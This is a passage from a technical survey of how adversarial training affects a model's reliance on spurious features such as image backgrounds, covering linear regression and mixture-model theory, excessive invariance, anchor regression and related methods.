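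For ℓ2 budgets the result of this trade-off has an exact form. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, showed that the best weights are:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σβ

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number that depends on the budget. Ridge regression with penalty λ and unlimited data has the same solution. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as in the model of Javanmard and colleagues, Σ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to β/(1 + λ). Every weight shrinks by the same factor, so a weight of zero stays at zero. A spurious feature can therefore get a nonzero weight only if features are correlated, in which case, as Xing and colleagues point out, the solution no longer keeps the zeros in β.

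Xing and colleagues also found two thresholds for the case without label noise. Below the first, the solution is exactly β, and above the second, every weight is zero. Label noise removes the first threshold. Setting the gradient of the closed form to zero gives:

λ = (ε² + cεs/‖w‖₂) / (1 + cε‖w‖₂/s)

With noisy labels s is always positive, so λ is positive for any budget above zero, and at least a little weight moves.

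To see how much, suppose one core and one spurious feature each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the label equals the core feature exactly. The table gives the ℓ2 solution at several budgets and its mean squared error on clean inputs if the correlation stays at 0.9, disappears, or reverses. The last column gives the error of a model trained with the same budget but without the spurious feature. These illustrative figures are calculated from the formulas above.

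| Budget ε | Weights (core, spurious) | Spurious share of squared weight | Error at correlation 0.9 | Error at correlation 0 | Error at correlation −0.9 | Error of core-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | (1, 0) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | (0.73, 0.22) | 9% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.92 | (0.50, 0.31) | 28% | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 1.15 | (0.37, 0.28) | 36% | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
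| 1.70 | (0, 0) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Standard training would have zero error in every row because it uses only the core feature. With adversarial training, the model relies more on the spurious feature as the perturbation budget grows, and its error when the correlation reverses also increases.

At ε = 1.15, the model with both features does better than the core-only model even when the correlation disappears, because adversarial training has shrunk the core-only model's single weight almost to zero. The spurious feature makes the model more sensitive to the shift but also keeps it useful under a strong attack. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how far the correlation moves.

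These budgets are large, since each feature has a standard deviation of 1. In this example nothing changes below ε = 0.35, although with label noise the change would begin at a smaller ε.

### Simulations with five features

Moayeri and colleagues minimised their closed form numerically for two core and three spurious features. They built the features from five independent standard Gaussian variables, z₁ to z₅:

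core: z₁ + z₂/2 and z₁/2 + z₂

spurious: ηz₁ + ηz₂ + z₃, and the same with z₄ or z₅ in place of z₃

After rescaling, every feature has variance 1. The label is the sum of the two core features plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The parameter η controls each spurious feature's correlation with the label, which is about 0.33 at η = 0.25 and about 0.58 at η = 0.5.

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose as the budget grew. Under ℓ2, the strength of the correlation limits this increase. As the budget approaches the point where all weights reach zero, each weight in Xing and colleagues' formula becomes proportional to the feature's covariance with the label. For these five features, the spurious share then approaches about 16% at η = 0.25 and 36% at η = 0.5.

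Under ℓ1, the spurious features' share levels off at (m − c)/m, where m is the number of features and c is the number of core features. With two core features out of five, that is 60%. Moayeri and colleagues found the same plateau in simulations with 4 and 10 core features and various totals. It occurs because the ℓ1 adversary's effect depends only on the largest weight. Once the budget is large, the model gains by raising every other useful weight to the same level, so the share depends only on how many features of each type there are. With 4 core and 12 spurious features, it would be 75%, even if each spurious feature were a much weaker predictor than each core one.

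Under ℓ∞ adversarial training, the model ignored the spurious features when all features had the same scale. When Moayeri and colleagues multiplied the spurious features by a constant, the spurious share rose with both the constant and the perturbation budget. They concluded that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on spurious features only when those features have a larger scale than the core ones.

That condition fits the simulated data, but it does not follow from Theorem 1, and it can fail if scale means how much a feature varies. Suppose the label is the sum of four independent core features, each with variance 1, and one spurious feature is almost exactly half that sum, so its variance is also 1. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift the prediction by 4ε if the model uses the core features, which need four weights of 1, but only by 2ε if it uses the spurious feature, which needs a single weight of 2.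 Adversarial training under ℓ∞ can therefore favour a shortcut that summarises many separate core features, even when the shortcut's scale is no larger than theirs. An image background may well be such a shortcut, since one patch of water stands in for many details of the bird.

The last simulation tested what happens when the correlations break. Moayeri and colleagues trained one model on all five features and another on only the two core features, with η = 0.25. For the ℓ∞ test, they made the spurious features three times as large because the model would otherwise have ignored them. They then added random noise to the coefficients that generate the spurious features. Before they added the noise, the model with all features had a higher loss than the core-only model in some settings and a lower loss in others (see the table above). Afterward, the model with all features was consistently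 more vulnerable.

Besides breaking correlations, adding independent noise with variance v to all five coefficients of a spurious feature raises that feature's variance by 5v on average. Some of the extra loss therefore comes from larger spurious inputs rather than from a changed link to the label. The result is still in the direction the theory predicts, because the core-only model has no spurious weights for either change to affect.

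### Adversarial training as regularisation

Because the adversary acts through the size of the weights, results on ordinary weight penalties are also relevant. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied ridge regression on Gaussian data with core and spurious features, where the label depends only on the core features. They replaced an input's core features with those of an unrelated input, for example by putting a truck in front of a boat's background, and measured the covariance between the model's output and the original label. A positive covariance means that the background shifts the prediction towards "boat".

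With no penalty and enough data to determine the weights, this covariance is zero on average. It rises as the penalty grows, then falls back towards zero because a very large penalty shrinks every output. In the two-feature example above, it goes from 0 to 0.20, 0.28, 0.25 and back to 0 as the budget increases, while the spurious share of the weights keeps rising until the weights vanish. So at large budgets, the spurious feature can have a large share of the weights but little effect on predictions.

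Bombari and Mondelli also proved that, when examples greatly outnumber features, the penalty that gives the lowest error on new data from the same distribution lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature still increases with the penalty. Anyone who tunes the penalty on such data will therefore accept some reliance on the shortcut without seeing any sign of harm. Unlike Theorem 1, their result covers finite samples, and it holds without an adversary. Increased reliance on shortcuts is thus partly a general effect of shrinking weights when features are correlated, and ℓ2 adversarial training is one way of shrinking them.

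The comparison with standard training changes when there are more features than training examples, because many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, for every budget below a certain threshold, adversarial training picks the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. For an ℓ2 budget, this is the fit with the smallest Euclidean length, which standard training by gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero. An ℓ2 budget below the threshold therefore adds no reliance on spurious features. Above the threshold, the solution changes abruptly and no longer fits the training data perfectly.

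Other papers analyze how well adversarial regression recovers the true weights or predictions from limited data. Ribeiro and colleagues bounded the prediction error for ℓ∞ budgets proportional to √(log m / n), where n is the number of examples. The error then falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and the right budget does not depend on how noisy the labels are. In *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, Xie and Huo (2024) proved a faster rate of 1/n when few true weights are non-zero and the features are not too strongly correlated.

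Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, extended both rates to a family of methods in which the adversary can give some examples a larger budget than others. The family ranges from ordinary adversarial training to the square-root Lasso, a relative of the Lasso that needs no estimate of the noise. Because the same dual norm appears throughout the family, the relative penalty on core and spurious weights depends on how the adversary's budget is measured within an example, not on how it is divided between examples.

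These guarantees apply to a budget that shrinks as the data grow. Ignoring changes in m, the budget for a hundred times as many examples is one tenth the size. The predictions then approach those of β, which has no spurious weights. Moayeri and colleagues instead keep the budget fixed, as people usually do when they train image classifiers. With a fixed budget, more data only brings the solution closer to the biased one, so the two results don't contradict each other.

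The guarantees also concern prediction error on the training inputs. If a spurious feature nearly copies a core feature in those inputs, using one instead of the other hardly changes the error, so a small error doesn't show which feature the model uses. Strong correlation can also rule out the faster rate. In a simulation with two correlated features, Stefansson and colleagues saw the error fall at the slower 1/√n rate.

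### Limits of the linear model

One of the two limits Moayeri and colleagues name for Theorem 1 is its assumption that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This is reasonable for a bird in front of a background, but an object's colour can also be a shortcut, and it shares its pixels with the object's shape. A single change to those pixels could then damage both cues without using more of the adversary's budget, which would weaken the argument that more features force the adversary to spread that budget.

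The theorem's other limit is that it concerns the average loss over the whole population, not the loss on a finite training set. Moayeri and colleagues note that finite samples are hard to analyse even for ℓ2 budgets. Results from Javanmard and colleagues suggest that the difference matters. With fewer examples than features, small and moderate budgets lowered the error on clean data. With ten times as many examples as features, adversarial training gave almost no benefit and soon raised the error. Their features were uncorrelated, so the benefit was unrelated to shortcuts, but when data are scarce it could offset some of the harm from shortcuts.

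Moayeri and colleagues also acknowledge a result that their theory does not explain. In their tests on image models, some networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets relied on backgrounds less than standard networks did. The linear model can't produce such a reduction because its standard solution already gives spurious features no weight. Real networks can rely on spurious features even under standard training. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and it clearly relied on the spurious feature even with almost no weight penalty. They proved that a related model, with a very large number of fixed random features and only its last layer trained, behaves like linear regression with a positive ridge penalty even when the explicit penalty is zero.

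Training against an ℓ∞ adversary can increase or decrease reliance on the shortcut from such a baseline. In the example of the exact copy, gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest Euclidean length that fit the data. If the copy is a third of the core feature's size, those weights are 0.9 on the core feature and 0.3 on the copy. Training with a small ℓ∞ budget changes them to 1 and 0, which removes the shortcut. If the copy is three times the core feature's size, gradient descent gives 0.1 and 0.3, and the same training changes them to 0 and 0.33, which removes the core feature. The first case may explain some of the reductions in image models, though nobody has shown that the backgrounds in those tests were small relative to the core features.

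## The case that the outcome depends on the data

In the regression model of Moayeri and colleagues, standard training produces no reliance on the shortcut, so adversarial training can only raise reliance or leave it at zero. Wang and colleagues study a classification problem in which standard training already produces reliance on the shortcut, so adversarial training can raise or lower it. Which of these happens depends on both the data and the norm used to limit the adversarial perturbations.

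The work appeared in April 2026 as a poster at the *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop reviews submissions double-blind but does not archive them.

### A noisy core feature

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has two hidden attributes. The core attribute always equals y. The spurious attribute a equals y with probability ζ and −y otherwise. The classifier sees only a noisy feature for each attribute:

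core feature ~ N(yμ₁, Σ₁)

spurious feature ~ N(aμ₂, Σ₂)

In Waterbirds, a would be the background and ζ would be 0.95. Examples with a = y form the majority, and the others form the minority.

The separability of the core feature is m₁ = μ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹μ₁, and m₂ is the same quantity for the spurious feature. For a single feature with variance 1, separability is the square of the mean. Such a feature predicts its attribute correctly 69% of the time if its mean is 0.5, and 99.9% if its mean is 3.

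Because the core feature is noisy, the background still tells the classifier something about the label after it has used the bird. Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, worked out how much a linear classifier should use it if the only aim is accuracy on the training distribution. The best weights are Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ on the core feature and τΣ₂⁻¹μ₂ on the spurious one, where τ solves:

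τ = tanh( ½ ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − m₁m₂τ/(m₁ + m₂τ²) )

This is a fixed-point equation, since τ appears on both sides. A small change in the weights only affects examples near the decision boundary, and τ is the majority's share of those borderline examples minus the minority's share. If borderline examples were a fair sample of the data, ζ = 0.95 would give τ = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which is what the logarithm gives by itself. But majority examples are less often borderline because both features point to the right class, and the subtracted term corrects for this.

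Suppose both features have variance 1, the core mean is 1, the spurious mean is 2 and ζ = 0.95. Then τ is 0.45, and the weight on the spurious feature is 0.89 times the weight on the core feature. If the means are swapped, the ratio falls to 0.35.

The equation can have three solutions, each with a different level of reliance on the spurious feature, when ζ is close to 1 and that feature is much easier to separate than the other. Wang and Wang give the threshold as m₂ = m₁ + 4√(m₁ + 1) + 4. When m₂ is below this value, the solution is unique and τ rises steadily with ζ.

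### Two rounds of fitting

Wang and colleagues add an adversary to this model. They fit a classifier to clean data, move every training example by the budget ε in the direction that most increases that classifier's loss, and fit a second classifier to the moved data. This procedure does not solve the min-max problem directly. They then compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious attribute matches the label half the time.

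For a linear classifier, the most harmful direction is the same for every example in a class. The perturbation therefore shifts each class mean by −yεΔ, where Δ has a core part δ₁ and a spurious part δ₂. As usual for a linear score, Δ contains the signs of the first classifier's weights under ℓ∞ and is proportional to the weights under ℓ2. The second classifier's weights are:

core: Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − εδ₁)

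spurious: Σ₂⁻¹(cμ₂ − εδ₂)

Here c has the same role as τ, and it solves a longer version of the same equation:

c = tanh( ½ ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − φ(c) )

φ(c) = (m₁ − 2εn₁ − cεn₂ + ε²n₃)(cm₂ − εn₂) / (m₁ + c²m₂ − 2εn₁ − 2cεn₂ + ε²n₃)

(The theorem as printed has τ instead of c in two places, but its proof gives this form.)

The logarithm again stands for the strength of the correlation, and φ for the fact that majority examples lie farther from the boundary. The new quantities describe the perturbation:

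- n₁ = μ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ₁ is the rate at which the perturbation removes the core signal.
- n₂ = μ₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹δ₂ is the same rate for the spurious signal.
- n₃ = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ is the squared size of the perturbation relative to the noise, and it hardly matters when ε is small.

With ε = 0, φ(c) reduces to the subtracted term in the equation of Wang and Wang.

### When perturbations help and when they hurt

Wang and colleagues solved these equations for features with variance 1, means from 0.5 to 3 and a budget of 0.01. For the ℓ2 norm, they multiplied the budget by √2 to account for the two dimensions, which made it about 0.014.

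Adversarial training with either norm could lower accuracy on the balanced test data when the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature and the correlation was severe. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the correlation was weaker, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate.

The table gives four examples, calculated from the equations above with the same budgets. Changes are in percentage points of minority-group accuracy.

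| Core mean | Spurious mean | ζ | Minority accuracy, standard training | Change with ℓ∞ | Change with ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 28.0% | −0.99 | −1.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 79.8% | +0.07 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 90.4% | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 94.1% | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Two effects explain the pattern, though the paper does not separate them. One raises reliance under both norms. The perturbation pushes all examples towards the boundary, and because majority examples started farther away, the number of borderline majority examples grows by a larger factor than the number of borderline minority examples. Fitting the majority then improves the second classifier's performance more. In the top row, c rises from 0.445 to 0.458.

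The other effect occurs only under ℓ∞. With variance 1, the ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts 0.01 from both weights, so the smaller weight loses a larger fraction of its value. In the bottom row, the core weight falls from 2 to 1.99, or 0.5%. The spurious weight falls from 0.693 to 0.686, or 1%, even though c rises slightly, so the classifier relies less on the shortcut.

An ℓ2 perturbation shrinks both weights by the same fraction, so nothing offsets the growing influence of the majority. With two features of equal variance, a small ℓ2 perturbation therefore increases reliance on the shortcut whenever the first classifier uses it at all.

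Small ℓ∞ perturbations can go from helping to hurting as the correlation, ζ, gets stronger. With a core mean of 1 and a spurious mean of 2, they help up to a ζ of about 0.71 and hurt above it. If both means are 2, the threshold is about 0.86. With a core mean of 2 and a spurious mean of 1, there is no threshold, and ℓ∞ perturbations still help on very skewed data.

However, an easier core feature is not always enough. With a core mean of 3, a spurious mean of 2 and ζ = 0.99, the equations still give a loss, though it is less than a hundredth of a point. "Core easier to separate" is therefore a useful rule of thumb for this model.

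### How well the simulations agree

To check the theory, Wang and colleagues generated two-dimensional data from the same mixture. They trained linear classifiers on it using both the two-stage procedure and ordinary adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbation at every step. They mapped the change in accuracy for each combination of means and correlation strengths, and judged that both sets of maps matched the predicted ones.

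In some isolated settings on the two-stage maps, ℓ2 perturbations seemed to help. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise, since neighbouring settings did not show the same effect. That is plausible, because many of the predicted changes are only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

The agreement with step-by-step training is not very surprising. An ℓ∞ perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so if neither weight changes sign in the second round, a new adversary would choose the same perturbation again. The second classifier is then already the min-max solution for accuracy, and further rounds would change nothing. Under ℓ2 the direction shifts a little as the weights change, but the budget is so small that this hardly matters.

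With larger perturbations, the two-stage procedure can fail badly. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack reverses thousands of weak features, so a second classifier fitted to the attacked examples would associate those features with the wrong class and misclassify almost every clean example. Real adversarial training avoids this because the attack adapts to whatever sign the classifier gives each feature.

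A budget of 0.01 is 2% of the smallest mean that Wang and colleagues used, so the core feature was never at risk of such a reversal. Images may contain many faint features that are at risk, and the results provide little evidence about that case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete theory of adversarial training with repeated perturbations.

They also did not test the predictions on real data because, they say, separability is hard to measure there. The earlier paper suggests a way around this. Wang and Wang estimated the two separabilities from a model's test accuracy at two values of ζ, then used them to predict its accuracy at other values. They tried this with linear models on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and with deep networks on small photographs and a version of Waterbirds. The predictions fitted well in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and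 model. The exception was AlexNet, an older image network, on Waterbirds.

This is decent evidence that correlation strength and separability matter in real networks under standard training. It is harder to apply to adversarial training because a deep network learns its own features, so adversarial training could change how separable the bird and the background are inside the network. The mixture model holds both fixed.

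### Comparison with the regression theory

Much of the apparent conflict between the results of Wang and colleagues and those of Moayeri and colleagues comes from different assumptions about the data. Because the mixture's core feature is noisy, the shortcut is useful even without an adversary, which is never true in the regression model.

The choice of loss does not cause this difference. Fitting the mixture by least squares also gives the spurious feature a positive weight whenever ζ is above one half. With a core mean of 1, a spurious mean of 2 and ζ = 0.95, the spurious weight is 1.02 times the core weight, slightly above the ratio of 0.89 that maximises accuracy.

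Real image networks often rely on backgrounds after standard training, so the mixture seems the more realistic starting point. It could also explain why some ℓ∞-trained networks rely less on backgrounds, which the regression theory could not explain.

Both theories find that ℓ2 perturbations can increase reliance on spurious features, but for different reasons. In regression, the adversary makes it worthwhile to shrink the core weights and spread the prediction over more features. In a linear classifier, by contrast, shrinking all the weights together doesn't affect accuracy, because every predicted class stays the same. In the mixture, reliance increases because majority examples make up a larger share of those near the boundary. The ℓ2 finding is more credible with two separate mechanisms behind it than it would be with only one.

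The difference in budgets also doesn't mean the papers disagree. Moayeri and colleagues followed reliance up to budgets large enough to change the solution completely, while Wang and colleagues used 1% of a feature's standard deviation. In the two-feature regression example without label noise, budgets below 0.35 have no effect, so a budget of 0.01 would change nothing. As long as the weights keep their signs, one round against an ℓ∞ adversary reaches the same equilibrium as many rounds.

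Moayeri and colleagues concluded that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on spurious features only if those features have a larger scale than the core ones. But in the mixture it can do so even when the scales are equal, as the third row of the table shows. The effect that causes this depends on having majority and minority groups, which the regression model lacks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the outcome to separability, but their calculations cannot distinguish its effect from that of scale. They gave every feature a variance of 1, so a feature with a larger mean had both a larger scale and greater separability. The equations allow the two to differ. If the spurious feature in the bottom row of the table is multiplied by ten, including its noise, its separability stays the same, but an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 now barely affects it. The gain of 0.03 points on the minority group becomes a loss of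 0.03 points, even though the core feature is still easier to separate.

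## Which inputs the adversary is allowed to change

The adversaries in the previous sections could change every input, and much of the dispute stems from that choice. A model learns not to rely on the background if the adversary can change only the background, but if the adversary can also change the bird, the model may stop relying on the bird first.

### A threshold for each feature

A small example, meant only as an illustration, shows both outcomes. The label y is +1 or −1, and the core feature always equals y. The spurious feature equals βy with probability p and −βy otherwise, independently of the core feature once y is known. The loss is exponential, exp(−y · score), so for weights w_c on the core feature and w_s on the spurious one the average loss is:

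e^(−w_c) · [ p e^(−βw_s) + (1 − p) e^(βw_s) ]

Because this is a product, the two weights can be chosen separately. The core feature is never wrong, so the first factor keeps falling as w_c grows, and in practice training stops at a finite w_c. The bracket is smallest at w_s = (1/2β) ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 1.10 for β = 1 and p = 0.9. If training stops at w_c = 1, an example with a misleading spurious feature has a margin of 1 − 1.10 = −0.10, so the classifier mislabels it.

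Now let an adversary change the spurious feature alone, by up to ε. This lowers every margin by ε|w_s|, and the best weight becomes:

w_s = (1/2β) ln[ p(β − ε) / ((1 − p)(β + ε)) ]

The weight reaches zero at ε = (2p − 1)β and stays there for larger budgets. This threshold is the average of y times the spurious feature, so this is the same rule that removed the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. With β = 1 and p = 0.9, the weight falls from 1.10 at ε = 0 to 0.67 at ε = 0.4 and 0 at ε = 0.8. At ε = 0.4, the misleading example already has a clean margin of 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, so the classifier gets it right.

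If an ℓ∞ adversary can change both features, the first factor becomes e^(−(1 − ε)w_c). Once ε passes 1, any weight on the core feature raises the loss, so the model stops using it. The formula for w_s stays the same because an ℓ∞ adversary can change each feature by the full ε. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2, the adversary would have to divide its budget between the features, and the model could lower its loss by spreading its weight across them. The table shows the spurious feature's contribution to the score, βw_s, for two scales.

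| Budget ε | Spurious contribution, β = 1 | Spurious contribution, β = 3 | Core feature under an attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | kept |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | kept |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.83 | kept |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.67 | dropped |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.29 | dropped |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | dropped |

With β = 3, the model keeps using the shortcut until ε = 2.4. For ε between 1 and 2.4, it uses only the shortcut, so it is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time if the correlation reverses. The model drops the core feature before the shortcut whenever β is above 1/(2p − 1), which is only 1.25 for p = 0.9. If the adversary can change only the spurious feature, the model still drops the shortcut at ε = 2.4, but it uses the core feature at every ε.

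### Excessive invariance

In this example, a budget above 1 lets the adversary push the core feature past zero, so its sign indicates the other class while the label stays the same. Training then rewards the model for ignoring a change that should affect its output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the term *invariance-based adversarial example* for this kind of failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, it changes the class a person sees without changing the model's output.

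Standard training alone can produce this failure. Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position indicated the class. A standard ResNet made no errors on the training images but had a 73.8% error rate once the pixel was removed. When a background texture indicated the class instead, and the textures were shuffled at test time, the error rate was 87.8%. They attribute this to the usual cross-entropy loss, which doesn't push a network to use every feature that predicts the label once a few are enough.

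Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether adversarial training makes models more likely to miss changes that alter an image's true class. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they found a similar-looking digit of another class and moved the original towards it, changing no pixel by more than ε (an ℓ∞ budget). They asked 40 people to label the altered images. People agreed on a new class for 21 of the 100 images at ε = 0.3 and for 37 at ε = 0.4.

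On the images whose class had changed, an ordinary network agreed with the people 33% of the time at ε = 0.3, while a network adversarially trained with that budget never did. The samples are small, but across a series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell consistently as the budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary one.

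One model they tested had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy on the test digits under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it kept the original label for 96 but agreed with people only about 60% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee is correct, but it assumes the original label still applies after the digit is altered.

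Tramèr and colleagues explain the result with a model much like the threshold example. Their core feature is ±½ and always gives the true class. A second feature is ±1 and nearly always matches the core feature in the training data, but hardly at all elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second feature is almost perfectly accurate under attack for budgets up to 0.99, even though a change of ½ can alter the true class. Tramèr and colleagues call such features *overly robust*. One example in MNIST is the number of bright pixels, which helps predict the digit 8 and survives perturbations of 0.4.

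Adversarial training on photographs rarely uses a budget large enough to replace a whole object. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 perturbation of 19, while the ImageNet models that Moayeri and colleagues examined had budgets of at most 5. Small objects are easier to alter because a small perturbation can cover them. Faint core features, such as fine plumage markings, are also easier to alter because the change needed may fit within the budget.

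### Bounded shifts and causal models

Statisticians who work on causality have studied a similar worst-case problem:

min over b of max over F in 𝓕 of E_F[(Y − b·X)²]

*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) describes adversarial training and causal invariance in the same framework, where they differ in 𝓕, the set of distributions that the model might face. In adversarial training, 𝓕 contains the distributions produced by altering inputs after the label is fixed. In the causal version, it contains those produced by intervening in the process that generates the data, so the effects spread to the variables downstream.

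If 𝓕 contains interventions of any strength on every variable except Y, the best linear predictor uses only the causes of Y, with their causal coefficients. If any coefficient differs from its causal value, an intervention can push that input far enough to make the error arbitrarily large. *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (Meinshausen, 2018) shows that this solution is unique, and *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) extends the result to nonlinear predictors.

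Complete protection is expensive when real shifts are modest. As *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) points out, causal models often predict poorly under shifts of bounded strength. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, therefore put a limit on the shifts. Their method needs an *anchor* A, a variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the location or the laboratory that each example came from. The objective is:

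E[((Id − P_A)(Y − b·X))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − b·X))²]

P_A picks out the part of the error that A predicts, and Id − P_A picks out the rest. If A records the location, the second term measures how far the average error at each location is from zero, and γ sets its weight.

Their main theorem, for linear systems, equates this objective with a worst case:

objective = max over v in C of E_v[(Y − b·X)²], where C = { v : vvᵀ ≤ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ }

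The vector v is a shift added to the system, and M measures how strongly the anchor moves each variable. The inequality means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one has no negative eigenvalues. The adversary can therefore use the kinds of shift that the anchor caused in training, at up to √γ times their typical strength. Unlike an ordinary adversarial perturbation, a shift cannot depend on the noise in individual examples.

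Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with a hidden variable H that affects both X and Y:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

A is ±1 with equal probability, and H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but ordinary least squares estimates 1.67 because X is also correlated with H. The extra 0.67 acts like a shortcut, since it stops helping when something else moves X. Solving the objective gives b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table lists the mean squared error when X shifts by a fixed amount, calculated from the same equations.

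| γ | Coefficient b | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removes the anchor's effect first) | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| 1 (ordinary least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| ∞ (causal coefficient) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

As the bound grows, the coefficient approaches 1 and the error stops depending on the shift. In general, the coefficient approaches the *instrumental variables* estimate, which equals the causal coefficient if the anchor affects Y only through X. But for shifts up to about 3.5, the coefficient fitted with γ = 5 has a lower error than the causal coefficient.

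Ordinary adversarial training has a different limit as the perturbations grow. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that if the test inputs contain independent measurement error, ridge regression minimizes the worst-case loss over errors up to a given variance. Like an adversarial attack, this error changes X but not Y. In the example, ridge regression gives b = 5/(3 + γ), where γ is now the variance of the measurement error. As γ grows, b goes to 0, so ridge regression removes the causal part of the coefficient along with the shortcut. Anchor regression keeps the causal part because Y also changes when the adversary shifts X.

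The guarantee covers only directions in which the anchor moved the data. If backgrounds don't differ between the training locations, anchor regression offers no protection against a change of background. The causal coefficient doesn't protect against every shift either. In another example, where the shift affects H instead of X, it did worse than ordinary least squares and than anchor regression with γ = 5 at every strength tested.

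Later papers relax some of these limits. The set of shifts depends on averages over the training data, so a rare shift has little effect on it. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) changes the objective to address this. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) proves a guarantee for bounded shifts in nonlinear models.

### Defending chosen directions

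An adversary's budget can also differ between directions without any causal model. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, studied linear classifiers with very many features and examples, in a fixed ratio. Their training adversary can choose any perturbation inside an ellipsoid, whose shape comes from a *defence matrix* Σ_δ. Up to a constant, the attack lowers the margin of a classifier with weights θ by:

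ε √(θᵀ Σ_δ θ)

With the identity matrix, this is the usual ℓ2 penalty. A larger entry for one feature penalizes weight on that feature more, similar to the threshold example, where the adversary attacks only one feature.

Tanner and colleagues prove that if all the features are of one type, the errors with and without adversarial training converge as the amount of data grows. With two types, the choice of which features to defend still matters when data are plentiful. Shifting the defence towards the features that are easier to attack reduced the number of correctly classified examples that the attacker could get misclassified, but it raised the error on clean inputs.

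The result closest to the threshold example concerns the direction of the true weights, which generate the labels. When attack and defence both concentrated on directions at right angles to these weights, a large enough training budget eliminated the attack's effect without reducing accuracy. When both concentrated on the direction of the true weights instead, defending against the attack reduced accuracy on clean data, and an intermediate budget worked best.

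This supports attacking only what does not matter, but the directions that could be defended without losing accuracy in Tanner and colleagues' experiment are irrelevant to the label rather than spuriously correlated with it. In the threshold example, any budget above zero removes an irrelevant feature (p = 0.5), while removing a shortcut with p = 0.9 requires a budget of 0.8β. If the core feature is noisy, the person training the model will also see accuracy on the training distribution fall when the shortcut is removed.

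Tanner and colleagues also found that a uniform defence performs well against attacks because it most affects the features that are easiest to attack, which in their model are those with low variance. It does little to stop a model from relying on the background, which usually varies a great deal.

### Random noise along suspected shortcuts

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) tries to find the right directions automatically. Its method, SITAR, starts with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called latents, and rebuild the image from them. A penalty encourages each latent to capture a separate property, such as colour or stroke thickness. SITAR then measures the absolute correlation vⱼ between each latent and the label, and treats the most correlated latents as likely shortcuts.

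During training it adds Gaussian noise to each latent zⱼ in proportion to that correlation:

z̄ⱼ = zⱼ + α vⱼ eⱼ, with eⱼ ~ N(0, 1)

The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy latents, and a *consistency* term penalises any difference between its outputs on clean and noisy latents.

The noise is random, so this is not adversarial training, but the effect on the loss is similar. Pal and colleagues prove that, for small α, the classifier's objective is approximately:

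clean loss + α² Σⱼ vⱼ² (slopeⱼ + ½ curvatureⱼ)

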